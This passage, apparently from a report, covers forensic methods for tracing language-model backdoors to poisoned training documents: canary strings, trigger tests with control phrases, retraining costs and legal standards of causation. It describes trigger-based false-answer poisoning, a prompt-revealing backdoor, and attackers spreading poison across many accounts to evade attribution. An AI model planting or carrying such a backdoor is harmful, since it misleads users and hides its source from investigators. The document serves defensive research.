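Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, trained small models on 100 million tokens, with the same random string added to the end of many documents. They measured how far a model's loss on that string fell below its average loss on random strings they had not used. Detection improved as more documents carried the string, with little gain beyond about 200. Longer strings were easier to detect because the losses on unused strings varied less. When they increased the training data to as much as 12 billion tokens and kept 256 marked documents, the signal weakened in a model with 70 million parameters but hardly changed in one with 410 million.

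Wei and colleagues also found natural canaries in BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model trained on 341 billion tokens. Web forums contain many hashes, which are random-looking strings that a program computes from a file. They compared hashes in BLOOM's training data with random strings of the same format, and could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times. One 128-character hash stood out by 10 standard deviations after only 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100 to give a strong signal. Two hashes that appeared many times within a single document gave weak signals, so the number of separate documents matters too.

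These figures do not carry over directly to the invented case, whose corpus is 29 times larger than BLOOM's. Even 100 copies may not be enough if the string is too short. Copyright traps are sequences planted in a text to detect its unauthorised use. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that short and medium-length traps repeated 100 times did not help with any of the detection methods tested.

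A canary with an ordinary rank does not show that the developer left its source out of the training data. The model may have trained on the string and forgotten it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted text at different stages of pretraining and found that models could forget it if they stopped encountering it. The string may also never have reached the model, because web crawlers miss pages and developers extract and filter the text of a page before training. Graf and colleagues built HALFLIFE, an analysis to measure how much injected web content survives these stages. A filter that removes hidden code could delete the canary but keep a false claim on the same page.

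### Testing a trigger that nobody drew at random

Investigators can still apply part of this logic after a model misbehaves. In the invented case, they could write 999 control phrases that match the suspected trigger in length, grammar and word rarity, and check that none appears in the training data. They would then put the suspected trigger and each control into the same prompts and measure how often the model gives the false answer. A rate of 62% for the suspected trigger and at most 4% for any control would be good evidence that the model is responding to that particular phrase rather than to unfamiliar words in general.

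If a suspected trigger ranks first among 1,000 phrases, investigators can't claim p = 0.001 when they chose the phrase after noticing that it produced a false answer. Even on a clean model, the worst of a million phrases would outrank almost any 999 controls. The comparison is stronger if the investigators find the phrase in suspicious documents before they test the model. If they test 20 phrases from those documents, they should multiply the smallest p-value by 20, which turns 0.001 into 0.02.

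Even then, the phrase was not chosen at random. An attacker may have picked a real name or a political expression that already has associations in ordinary text. The Tibet prompts in CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 had such associations. The phrase may also appear on legitimate pages outside the suspect set, while the controls appear nowhere, so a difference could come from any page that contains the phrase. A second set of controls, phrases that each appear in about 400 unrelated documents, would show whether any repeated phrase has a similar effect.

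If the suspected trigger is a random-looking code, the comparison is closer to a real canary test. Nobody generated the BLOOM hashes for an experiment, but a hash function produces nearly random strings, so other random strings of the same format were fair controls. Investigators could use the same kind of controls for a poisoner's trigger if it really was chosen at random.

It is harder to decide how closely the controls should resemble the trigger. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) studied this for image classifiers in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*. They compared a model's response to a suspected training image with its responses to "neighbours", similar images it had not trained on. When neighbours were too close to a training image, they received similar scores because the model had memorised that image, which hid the evidence that it had been in the training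 data. Neighbours that were too different were poor guides to how a model not trained on the image would respond.

Rita and colleagues could not find a rule for choosing the right distance in advance. Their best version found 85.0% of the marked training images in CIFAR-10 at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 23.4% for an earlier single-model method and 97.0% for a method that trains extra models. That version scored the neighbours on a checkpoint saved early in training, which outsiders rarely have. Rita and colleagues did not test language models. Close synonyms of a trigger phrase may set off the same behaviour, so investigators should use controls at several degrees of similarity and report all the results.

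### SIGIL's claim to be fit for court

In *SIGIL*, Weinberg (2026) proposes a canary method intended for use in court. Before publishing a set of documents, the owner adds subtle marks to some of them, such as rare words, invented phrases, unusual word orders, distinctive false claims and identifiers in code comments. The owner later compares the probabilities a model gives to 30 queries about the marks with those it gives to matched controls, and uses a standard statistical test to decide whether the difference is larger than expected by chance.

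Weinberg reports that with 10% of the documents marked and a 7-billion-parameter model, the method detects training 73.4% of the time at a 1% false-positive rate. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 73, meaning a positive result is about 73 times as probable if the model trained on the documents as if it did not.

These figures come from a simulator, and Weinberg acknowledges that he trained no language models. The 36,000 trials are random draws from bell curves, and a formula sets how far training on the marked documents shifts the average. The detection rates therefore mostly follow from the formula, which adds a shift for model size and mark type even when no documents are marked. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this added shift makes up roughly two-fifths of the total when 10% of the documents are marked, and most of it when 0.1% are.

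The 73.4% also conflicts with the average score Weinberg reports for that condition, which is 2.35. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is 2.326, so if the scores are spread evenly around their average, only about half would pass, giving a likelihood ratio of about 50. The paper's main table gives a detection rate of 77.8% for the same condition, but at a 5% false-positive rate, so the likelihood ratio is about 16. With 0.1% of the documents marked, the detection rate falls to 43.8% and the ratio to about 9.

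The simulator's false-positive rate also rests on an assumption, that a model that has not trained on the documents gives the marks and the controls the same average probability. A real model might give an invented phrase or a false claim a higher probability than its control even without that training, because the marks were not drawn at random from a set of equally likely strings. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee requires such a draw, so it does not apply here.

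SIGIL's 10% is a share of the owner's documents, not of the whole training corpus. Ten per cent of a corpus would be far more than in realistic poisoning, such as the 0.00016% that was enough in the largest model trained by Souly and colleagues. An owner who marked 1,000 of 10,000 documents would have marked only one in ten million of the documents in the invented corpus. The simulator has no input for the number of marked documents or the size of the corpus, only for percentages, so it can't show whether 1,000 marked documents would be enough.

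### A source is not a cause

Suppose a website put a canary on all its pages, including the 400 suspect documents, and the canary ranks first among 1,000 strings. This is strong evidence that text from the site, or copies of it, reached the model. But the canary would still rank first if the model had learned the false answer from a different site, or from a reward during later training.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put canaries and a working backdoor into the same training run, along with several unrelated experiments. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, of which 235 million (about 0.1%) were poison. Much of the poison taught the model to reveal its prompt after a trigger. They measured the backdoor by how much of the prompt the model revealed, and measured memorisation of the canaries separately. Canaries made from rare tokens left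 the strongest traces. Repeating a canary 16 times doubled its measured leakage compared with a single appearance, but none of the canary measurements would have shown whether the model had a backdoor.

Canaries can still improve a removal experiment. If the suspect documents carry a canary, it should rank no higher than chance in models retrained without them. If it continues to rank first, the corpus probably contains copies that the investigators missed, so a false answer that persists after retraining is not evidence that the documents were harmless.

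### Planting canaries by source

A developer who adds a different canary to each data source before training can use them to narrow a later search. In Wei, Wang and Jia's experiments, independent random strings hardly interfered with one another, and a developer can test many in one training run. Suppose there are 1,000 sources, each with its own string in several hundred documents. If the developer flags only canaries that rank first among 10,000 strings, chance should produce about 0.1 false alarms across all the sources. With 1,000 comparison strings, the expected number is about one.

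Sources flagged by a canary comparison left a measurable trace in the model, so investigators can start by retraining without them, one group at a time. The comparison helps most when the poisoned documents share no phrase to search for, or when a regulator can query the model but can't inspect the corpus. Unflagged sources remain possible causes, because the model may have learned the behaviour from them without memorising their canaries.

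Canaries can also help estimate when a developer copied a website. If the site changes its string every month, a high rank for the January string and an ordinary rank for the April one suggest that the developer copied the site before April. Documents that first appeared there in April would then be less likely to have caused the behaviour.

*DebugLM* (2026) describes a more direct way to link an answer to a source. It assigns each data source a tag and trains the model on two versions of every example, one ordinary and one in which the model also produces the source's tag. When an investigator adds a special token to a prompt, the model gives its usual answer along with a tag. In the invented case, the investigators could request tags on prompts that produce the false answer, then test the source identified by the tag by removal. The tag is the model's learned prediction, and it may be wrong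 for a behaviour that came from several sources combined.

Whoever plants the canaries needs a record of which strings they drew and when. Without one, a website owner could query a finished model, find a string that happens to rank high, and claim to have planted it. Weinberg's procedure therefore places a sealed record of the canaries with a third party before publication. An attacker could still copy a site's canary onto other pages, and a high rank would then point to that site even if the developer had never collected anything from it.

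## What does each test cost for the largest models?

Ranking a canary among 1,000 strings would take the model in the invented case about half a minute on one chip. Retraining that model ten times, five with the 400 suspect documents and five without, would take about 29 million hours on the same chip. Both figures come from counting arithmetic operations.

### The compute for one training run

A common rule of thumb for the compute in a training run is

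operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model first calculates its prediction. This forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates the gradient, normally costs about twice as much, as Reddy and colleagues note, so the total is about six operations per parameter. The 70-billion-parameter model and its 10 trillion tokens therefore need

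6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Language models are trained on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. An Nvidia H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision typical of training, but it spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips. If it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, one run takes about 2.9 million GPU-hours, or 12 days on 10,000 GPUs.

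GPU rental prices depend on the chip, the contract and the date. The costs below assume an illustrative rate of $2 per GPU-hour and scale in proportion to the real rate. The designs are those discussed earlier for removal experiments.

| Design | Runs | GPU-hours | Price at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, three seeds each | 6 | 17.5 million | $35 million |
| Two arms, five seeds each | 10 | 29 million | $58 million |
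| Four arms, three seeds each | 12 | 35 million | $70 million |
| All five arms, five seeds each | 25 | 73 million | $146 million |

These estimates may be too low. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens in 15 days with eight H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours. By the rule, each of their chips averaged about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, less than half the speed assumed here. At that speed, one training run of the accused model would take 6.4 million GPU-hours.

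The rule also covers only the text that the model trains on, so it leaves out the compute the model uses to generate its own answers in reinforcement learning.

Outsiders can't do this calculation with any confidence for the largest commercial models, because developers of closed models generally don't disclose the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the compute used for reinforcement learning. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those the rule should count only that fraction. The invented case is probably small compared with the largest models. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as many tokens, would need 100 times the compute. One run would take about 290 million GPU-hours, and ten runs would cost $5.8 billion at the assumed price.

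### Replicas and partial runs

Training a replica with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 420 GPU-hours. One run costs $830 and ten cost $8,300, about one seven-thousandth of the price of the same experiment at full size. At the speed Bordt and Pawelczyk achieved, each replica would take about 900 GPU-hours, which a university laboratory could still manage.

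A dose-response series, which addresses the separate problem of whether a replica responds as the suspect model did, takes more runs. Six doses with five seeds each make 30 models per corpus size. For corpora of 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, the whole series takes about 14,000 GPU-hours. Adding a third corpus of 1 trillion tokens takes another 125,000 GPU-hours and would bring the total cost to about $280,000, or roughly 5% of the cost of one full-size run.

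Repeating only the fine-tuning of the model under investigation takes far less compute than repeating its pretraining. One pass through a million examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 290 GPU-hours, so ten such runs cost about $5,800. When investigators know that the suspect documents were in the fine-tuning data, they have little financial reason to use a replica instead.

### Searching the corpus costs about as much as training

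To score a document with a gradient method, investigators run the same forward and backward passes on it as in training. Scoring all 10 billion documents once therefore takes about 2.9 million GPU-hours, the same as a training run that reads the corpus once.

The largest measurement so far is consistent with this. Li and colleagues took 186 to 200 hours on two H200 GPUs to build LoRIF's index of stored gradients for a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. They cut every example off at 512 tokens, so the data held at most 1.9 billion tokens. At the same speed, 10 trillion tokens would take at least 1.9 million GPU-hours. They acknowledge that this pass over the data can still be a substantial expense.

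Scoring only the 400 suspect documents takes about seven minutes on one GPU. Estimating the curvature from a sample of a million documents adds about 290 GPU-hours.

Whether the full search is worth running depends on the experiments planned after it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) that researchers should count all the compute attribution uses, including indexing, scoring and the experiments that check its findings, before comparing it with simpler methods. A complete search adds a tenth to the compute a developer needs for ten full retraining runs. It would take 700 times as much compute as ten replicas, which may be all an investigator can run.

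### Cheaper searches and what they miss

Keyword prefiltering saves the most compute. If investigators score only the 10,000 documents whose words best match the false answer, the gradients take about 3 GPU-hours. But they would miss pages that word the false claim differently and any cause that doesn't resemble the answer, such as the insecure code described earlier. If they filter by the suspicious phrase, they can't find out whether pages without it taught the model the claim.

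Sampling works well when thousands of documents each contribute a little, but badly when a few documents matter. A random 1% of the corpus takes about 29,000 GPU-hours to score and contains about 4 of the 400 suspects. A 0.1% sample takes 2,900 GPU-hours but has a 67% chance of containing no suspects. Even if a sample contained some, the investigators would have to find the rest by looking for similar text.

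Another shortcut is to calculate gradients only for the last layers of the network. The backward pass starts from the output, so it can stop early, but the forward pass still runs through every layer. Since the forward pass is a third of the work, this saves at most two-thirds of the operations. Reddy and colleagues tested how well gradients from different numbers of layers predicted which maths questions a model would newly get right after training. The last two blocks of layers gave an AUC of 0.65 and the last four gave 0.684, while using six or eight gained little more. These results come from one task, and even the best score was modest. A document that mainly changed the earlier layers could get a low influence estimate even if it affected the answer.

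Li and colleagues also take a shortcut by cutting documents off at 512 tokens. Reddy and colleagues found that truncation saved time but judged it risky because it was unlikely to work for longer documents. The suspect documents are about 1,000 tokens long, so the search would miss a false claim in the second half of each.

Storing compressed gradients doesn't shorten the gradient pass, but investigators can then trace many answers without repeating it. At two bytes per parameter, one uncompressed gradient of the accused model fills 140 gigabytes, so the gradients for the invented corpus's 10 billion examples would fill 1.4 billion terabytes. Li and colleagues stored the gradients for their 70-billion-parameter model in 334 to 1,335 gibibytes, depending on the accuracy they wanted. That is roughly 94 to 377 kilobytes per example, so an index of the invented corpus would take about 0.9 to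 3.8 petabytes. The one-bit method of Heo and colleagues would reduce this to below 0.16 petabytes, if 16 kilobytes per example were also enough for a model of this size.

Compression loses information. On GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues' most compact storage of a large gradient took 16.6 gibibytes and reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.207. Without the last compression step, storage rose to 2,298 gibibytes and the score to 0.353. Reading the stored gradients also takes time. Running 1,000 queries against the 3.8 million examples took 223 seconds with the smaller index at 70 billion parameters. The same machine would need almost a week to read an index of 10 billion documents.

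Investigators of a single incident have few queries, so they may not need an index. On GPT-2 small, EK-FAC stored only 2.1 gibibytes and recalculated the training gradients for each batch of queries, which took 20 hours for 487 test passages. It also scored higher than LoRIF.

Finally, investigators can calculate the gradients on a smaller model. Using a model with 1 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, the full search takes about 42,000 GPU-hours, or $83,000. There is some evidence that the results carry over to larger models. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and co-authors, who used a 160-million-parameter model to find the training tokens that made it produce toxic text. Suppressing those tokens during pretraining cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to 1 billion parameters. But the larger models were trained on the same corpus, so the result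 may not hold for different data. Reddy and colleagues found in their maths test that shrinking the scoring model lost too much quality. The small model also has to show the behaviour. If it never gives the false answer after the phrase, its gradients are poor evidence about why the larger model does.

### How fast the methods have run

The fastest published search combines several of these shortcuts. In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues reported calculating gradients for 939,343 fine-tuning examples in 1 hour and 1 minute on eight H100s, using only the last four blocks of a 600-million-parameter model. At that rate, 10 billion documents of similar length would take about 87,000 GPU-hours, or one thirty-fourth of the estimate for full gradients on the accused model. The measured speed is still much slower than the rule based on counting operations would suggest. If the examples averaged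 1,000 tokens, that rule would give 25,000 GPU-hours for the same 10 billion documents, even with full gradients for a model that small.

Dagli and colleagues timed STRIDE on a single H100 with 500 test texts.

| Model | Training tokens | Time for STRIDE | Estimated time to train the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 million parameters | 2.7 billion | 2.6 hours | 3 GPU-hours |
| 537 million | 5.8 billion | 4.7 hours | 13 GPU-hours |
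| 897 million | 10.9 billion | 7.3 hours | 41 GPU-hours |
| 1.38 billion | 18.2 billion | 9.9 hours | 105 GPU-hours |

The last column applies the rule at the assumed speed. Training compute rose more than thirtyfold from the smallest model to the largest, while STRIDE's running time rose about fourfold. STRIDE spent almost all of that time fitting the add-ons that imitate training on each subset. Dagli and colleagues estimated that LoGRA would take 52 hours for the largest model, extrapolating from its speed on thousands of examples. Their comparison goes up to 18 billion tokens, and the invented corpus is 550 times larger. STRIDE's scores also predicted the results of retraining only weakly, which makes its speed matter less.

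### Many experiments in one training run

Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the compute needed for controlled experiments by running ten of them in a single pretraining run, an approach they call "Train Once, Answer All". The run took 2,880 GPU-hours, while separate runs would have taken about 28,800. Besides the poison and the canaries, they inserted texts about invented people and things, synthetic maths problems, leaked benchmark answers and several other kinds of data. In most of the experiments, the inserted data replaced ordinary text spread evenly through the corpus. Together, the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data.

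For comparison, the researchers used OLMo-2-1B, a public model that had started from the same random parameters and trained on the same batches without the insertions. They only had to repeat the last 10,000 of its 100,000 training steps, to match a change in the learning rate. On benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, the public model answered 55.51% correctly and the modified model 55.15%. The run with the insertions also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies, each of which had used its own training runs.

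Experiments that share a training run can change each other's results. Bordt and Pawelczyk treat experiments as independent if each would have the same distribution of outcomes whatever other experiments shared the run. To check for interference before a long run, they briefly continue training from a saved checkpoint, with data from one experiment making up about 1% of the text, and measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeat this for each experiment in turn, and finally insert all the data together. Two experiments interfere if the data from one changes the outcome of the other.

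The check found interference between standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. The check found no significant interference among the researchers' own experiments, although it was unsuitable for one of the ten. A short continuation could also miss an interaction that builds up over a whole run.

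An investigator could use the same idea to run the dose-response series with fewer replicas. For the 100-billion-token corpus, the series needs 30. The investigator could instead give each of the five non-zero doses its own invented phrase and false claim, put them all into one corpus, and train five replicas with different seeds. A sixth phrase that appears nowhere in the data would serve as the zero dose. This would take about 2,100 GPU-hours instead of 12,500.

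But interference is also most likely here. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise care when two experiments target similar behaviours, and all five doses teach the model to give a false answer after an unfamiliar phrase. A model might learn that habit from the 400-document dose and apply it to the phrase with only 4 documents, making the threshold look lower than it is. The investigator should train a few replicas with a single dose as a check, and swap the phrases between doses from seed to seed. The number of seeds still limits the strength of the evidence, since all the doses in one replica share the same random starting point.

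### Compute, access and claims compared

Lack of access can rule out a test regardless of its cost. OLMo 2 has public weights, data and training code, so outsiders could run any of these tests on it, though a canary test works only if someone planted strings before training. With a closed model, they can usually only send prompts and, if the developer allows it, read token probabilities.

The figures below are for the invented case.

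| Test | Compute | Access needed | Claim it can address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size removal, ten runs | 29 million GPU-hours | Whole corpus, training code and recipe | The documents were necessary |
| Full-size addition to clean data, ten runs | 29 million GPU-hours | A clean corpus, the suspects, training code and recipe | The documents are sufficient |
| Continuing from a checkpoint | The share of each run after the checkpoint | Saved checkpoint, record of data order, later data, training code | The documents mattered after that point |
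| Repeating fine-tuning, ten runs | 2,900 GPU-hours for a million examples | Pretrained weights, fine-tuning data, recipe | The documents were necessary in that stage |
| Replica experiment, ten runs | 4,200 GPU-hours, or about 9,000 at the slower measured speed | Sample of the corpus, the suspects, recipe | The documents were necessary or sufficient in the replica |
| Attribution over the whole corpus | About 2.9 million GPU-hours, less with shortcuts | Weights and whole corpus | Which documents to suspect |
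| Attribution for the 400 suspects | Minutes, plus about 290 GPU-hours for curvature | Weights, the suspects, sample of the corpus | The present answer is tied to what the suspects teach |
| Canary comparison | Under a GPU-minute for 1,000 strings | Token probabilities and a record of the planted string | Text from that source reached the model and left a trace |
| Trigger comparison with 999 control phrases | A few GPU-hours, depending on the number of prompts | Ability to send prompts | The behaviour depends on that phrase |

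## What would these tests prove to a court or an incident review?

How much testing is worth paying for depends on who has to be convinced. A developer can delete 400 documents on suspicion alone, because deleting them costs almost nothing. In a civil court, a claimant generally has to show that their case is more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities, or the preponderance of the evidence in the US. Criminal prosecutors have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard that the law doesn't express as a number.

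Regulators may ask for less proof. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) summarise the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for making groups of AI agents easier to investigate. Under those rules, companies have to report serious incidents within short deadlines and describe any causal link that is established or reasonably likely. The researchers add that the EU withdrew a measure that would have let courts presume causation unless the defendant disproved it.

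### Getting the results admitted

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs whether a jury hears an expert. Under the text printed by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the side that calls the expert must show that four conditions are each more likely than not to hold. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the opinion must apply those methods reliably to the case. The words "more likely than not" date from December 2023. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, explains that many courts had been leaving these conditions for the jury to weigh.

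To judge reliability, courts use the factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, list them as follows:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control its use
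- whether the relevant scientific community widely accepts it

Judges may weigh these flexibly. Some state courts apply the older *Frye* test, which asks only about general acceptance.

Removal and retraining does best on these factors. Researchers have tested it on planted poison, and the permutation test gives an exact false-positive rate for the runs performed. A randomly drawn canary also has a known maximum false-alarm rate. Attribution has no known error rate for a model under investigation, and its accuracy on planted poison has ranged from worse than chance to nearly perfect. An opposing lawyer would quote Yu and colleagues' call for caution when arguing the acceptance factor. There is no agreed standard for using any of the tests.

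The fourth condition of Rule 702 limits what an expert can conclude from these tests. Suppose retraining a 1-billion-parameter replica without the 400 suspect documents cuts its false-answer rate from 60% to 1%. An expert can reliably say that the documents were necessary for the replica's high false-answer rate. The expert would need a further argument to say the same about the original 70-billion-parameter model, and published experiments have produced conflicting results on whether poison affects small models more or less than large ones.

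The Advisory Committee says that Rule 702 covers AI output that a testifying expert relies on, for example when an AI model grades thousands of answers as true or false. The rule does not clearly cover a printed ranking submitted by a technician who doesn't know how the program works. The committee's draft Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four conditions in that situation and ordinarily require an expert. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June 2026 the Advisory Committee's parent committee declined to act on the draft and sent it back for further study.

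Abebe and colleagues point out that the standard for admitting evidence is low. The rules generally favour letting juries hear imperfect evidence and give it less weight, so a weak attribution study might well reach a jury, and the defence would then have to expose its faults.

### But-for causation

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises US common law in its Restatements. By its definition, an act is a factual cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Removing the suspected documents and retraining the model estimates whether the behaviour would have occurred without them.

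The leading criminal case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka died after a drug binge that included heroin bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law set a 20-year minimum sentence if the death "results from" the drug. A toxicologist and a medical examiner both called the heroin a contributing cause. Neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it, although the examiner said his death would have been "very less likely". The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the heroin had to be a but-for cause, at least where it was not enough to kill by itself.

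A but-for cause does not have to act alone. In the Court's example, poison given to a man weakened by several diseases is a but-for cause of his death if he would have lived without it, even though the diseases played a part. Likewise, the 400 documents can be a but-for cause of the false answer even if other pages made the model more likely to give it.

Attribution scores resemble the evidence that failed in *Burrage*. A high score means that a document contributes to the answer, but the model might give the same answer without it.

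A partial effect can still meet the civil standard. Suppose one user loses money because of one false answer, and retraining without the documents lowers the false-answer rate on prompts containing the phrase from 62% to 20%. Of every 62 false answers given by the original model, at most 20 would have been false anyway, so the documents made the difference in at least 42. The chance that they made the difference for this user is therefore at least 42/62, or about 68%, which is more likely than not but well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the rate fell only to 40%, the minimum would be about 35%, and the claimant would need other evidence.

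Courts meet a similar problem when a claimant blames a chemical for a disease that also has other causes. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*, the special difficulty in such cases is connecting a substance to a specific disease, and the claimant still has to prove factual causation. Lawyers separate general causation (the substance can cause the disease) from specific causation (it did so in this person). If the false answer appears when the 400 documents are added to clean data, that is evidence of general causation.

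The law also usually requires more than but-for causation. In *Burrage*, the Court described a second element, legal or proximate cause, which concerns matters such as whether the harm was foreseeable. Someone who put a false page on the web could argue that nobody could have predicted that a developer would train on it without checking, and retraining the model would not test that argument.

### Redundant poison

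The but-for test fails when several causes would each have been enough. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. Removing either fire alone would not have saved the house, so under the test neither counts as a cause.

According to Garmisa (2021), the 1939 and 1965 Restatements offered an alternative to the but-for test, based on whether the act was a "substantial" contributing factor. The third Restatement dropped this alternative, and the highest court in Massachusetts followed, preferring the but-for test in most cases. Section 27 of the third Restatement, quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center (2022), has a narrower rule that covers the two fires. Each of several acts counts as a factual cause if it would have been one at the same time had the others not happened.

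For poisoned documents, the answer depends on how many people planted them. Suppose again that any 200 of the 400 documents are enough to teach the model the false answer. If one person planted all 400, it is no defence that 200 would have been enough. The court would ask what would have happened without that person's conduct, and without the 400 documents the model would not have learned the false answer.

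Now suppose that two people, acting separately, planted 200 each.

| Training data | Expected false-answer rate |
|---|---|
| Both planters' documents | 62% |
| Only planter A's documents | 62% |
| Only planter B's documents | 62% |
| Neither planter's documents | 1% |

Removing only A's documents or only B's changes nothing, so each planter can say that their documents were not a but-for cause. Under section 27, both sets of documents are causes. To use that rule, investigators need all four arms, because the two middle rows show that each planter's documents were enough alone. At five seeds per arm, that is 20 training runs. In *Burrage* the Supreme Court did not decide whether such a rule applies to the drug law, since there was no evidence that the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

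If ten people planted 40 documents each, no one person's documents were necessary or sufficient, so section 27 as worded does not cover them. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a broader version of the but-for test, cited by Robertson (2009), in which a cause is a "necessary element of a sufficient set" (NESS). All ten planters are causes under NESS, because any five of them supplied 200 documents, which is just enough, and the set would fall short without any one of the five.

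At oral argument in *Burrage*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2013) discussed nearly the same puzzle, in which many people each add a drop of poison. Burrage's lawyer accepted that nobody is liable for the death if no single drop makes the difference, but said each person could still face charges such as attempt. Someone who planted 40 documents might be in the same position, and a prosecutor would then have to prove what they intended rather than what their documents did.

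An attacker could exploit this by spreading documents across many accounts. Sardianos and colleagues call the same manoeuvre among AI agents "attribution laundering" and propose a number that exposes it:

ρ = (effect of removing everyone − sum of the effects of removing each one alone) / effect of removing everyone

In the example with ten planters, removing any one has no effect and removing all ten lowers the rate by 61 points, so ρ = 61/61 = 1. If the individual effects added up to the joint effect, ρ would be 0. Sardianos and colleagues designed ρ for agents whose actions investigators can replay, and they warn against reading 1 − ρ as the share of harm that individuals caused. For documents, reporting ρ would at least keep ten separate null results from being read as clearing all ten planters. Sardianos and colleagues also recommend reporting a failed search as "no cause found" within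 the combinations tried, and never as exoneration.

### The five claims as evidence

| Claim | Test that bears on it | Is the false-positive rate known? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The documents were in the training data | Corpus search, random canary | Yes for a random canary, no for membership inference | Proof that the searched corpus is the one the developer used |
| The model learned from them | Random canary, verbatim extraction | Yes for a canary, roughly for extraction | A way to show that the model did not learn from them |
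| They were necessary | Removal and retraining | Yes for the runs performed, no for projections from a replica | Full-size runs, or evidence that the replica responds as the accused model does |
| They were sufficient | Adding them to clean data | Yes for the runs performed, no for projections from a replica | The original recipe, and a base corpus like the original |
| Someone planted them to cause the behaviour | None | No test to rate | Evidence about the author |

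The rates in the table cover only false accusations. How often a test misses a real cause is harder to know because it depends on the size of the effect. With three models per arm, a test will often miss a 10-point drop in the false-answer rate from removing the suspect set if the rate also varies by 10 points between runs. An expert who reports "no significant difference" should therefore say how large an effect the experiment could have detected.

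A known rate also has to come from real models, which rules out SIGIL's simulated one.

No improvement in the tests will help with the fifth claim. The term "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a scanning error, but if a saboteur had planted it word for word in the same papers, retraining without those papers would give the same result. The likelihood ratio between a scanning error and sabotage is therefore 1, however many seeds the investigators use.

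Evidence that someone planted the documents comes from ordinary investigation. In the invented case it might include 400 pages posted in one week from newly opened accounts, text hidden from human readers but visible to web crawlers, or payments to the people who posted the pages. The developer's logs might show someone trying the phrase on the model soon after release, before anyone had reported the problem. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, since websites copy one another's articles and a curious user may try odd phrases. The wording of the trigger also matters, because a random string of characters followed by a specific false claim is hard to explain as an honest mistake, while a common political phrase is not.

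### From a flag to a probability

Suppose investigators have divided a corpus into 10,000 candidate sets of documents, of which 1% (100 sets) contributed to a bad behaviour. They screen the sets with a method that flags 90% of the responsible ones and, by mistake, 5% of the others. These figures are illustrative. The screening flags 90 responsible sets and 5% of 9,900, or 495, innocent ones. The probability that a flagged set is responsible is

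90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

Only one set in 100 is responsible for the behaviour, so most flags are false even with a 5% false-positive rate. That rate does not make a flagged set 95% likely to be responsible.

Odds make it easier to add more evidence. The odds that a set is responsible start at 1 to 99. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18, which raises the odds to 18 to 99, the same 15% probability as before. If the investigators retrain without the set and get a result with a likelihood ratio of 50, the odds become 900 to 99, or about 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%. This final probability depends heavily on the starting share.

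| Share of candidate sets that are responsible | Probability after the flag | Probability after the flag and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 47% |
| 1% | 15% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 99% |

Nobody has measured this share for real incidents, so an expert should present the calculation for several values. In the top row, the accusation is still slightly more likely to be false than true, even with a strong retraining result.

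Reaching a likelihood ratio of 50 also takes more training runs than a small experiment provides. If investigators accept only complete separation between the two arms, three models per arm give a false-positive rate of 1 in 20. The ratio then can't exceed 20, which raises a prior probability of 15% to 78% at most. Four models per arm give a false-positive rate of 1 in 70, and the ratio reaches 50 if document sets that did cause the behaviour produce complete separation at least 71% of the time.

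Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the screening and the retraining don't make the same mistakes. But an attribution method can flag a set of documents because they cover the topic of the false answer, and removing them can change the answer for the same reason. The matched-removal arm protects against this.

Courts already hear likelihood ratios from software that interprets mixed DNA samples. Abebe and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which two leading programs reached different conclusions from the same sample. The ratio depends on assumptions about how the evidence would look if the accused were not involved. For poisoned documents, those assumptions have to cover every cause other than poisoning that could produce the same false answer.

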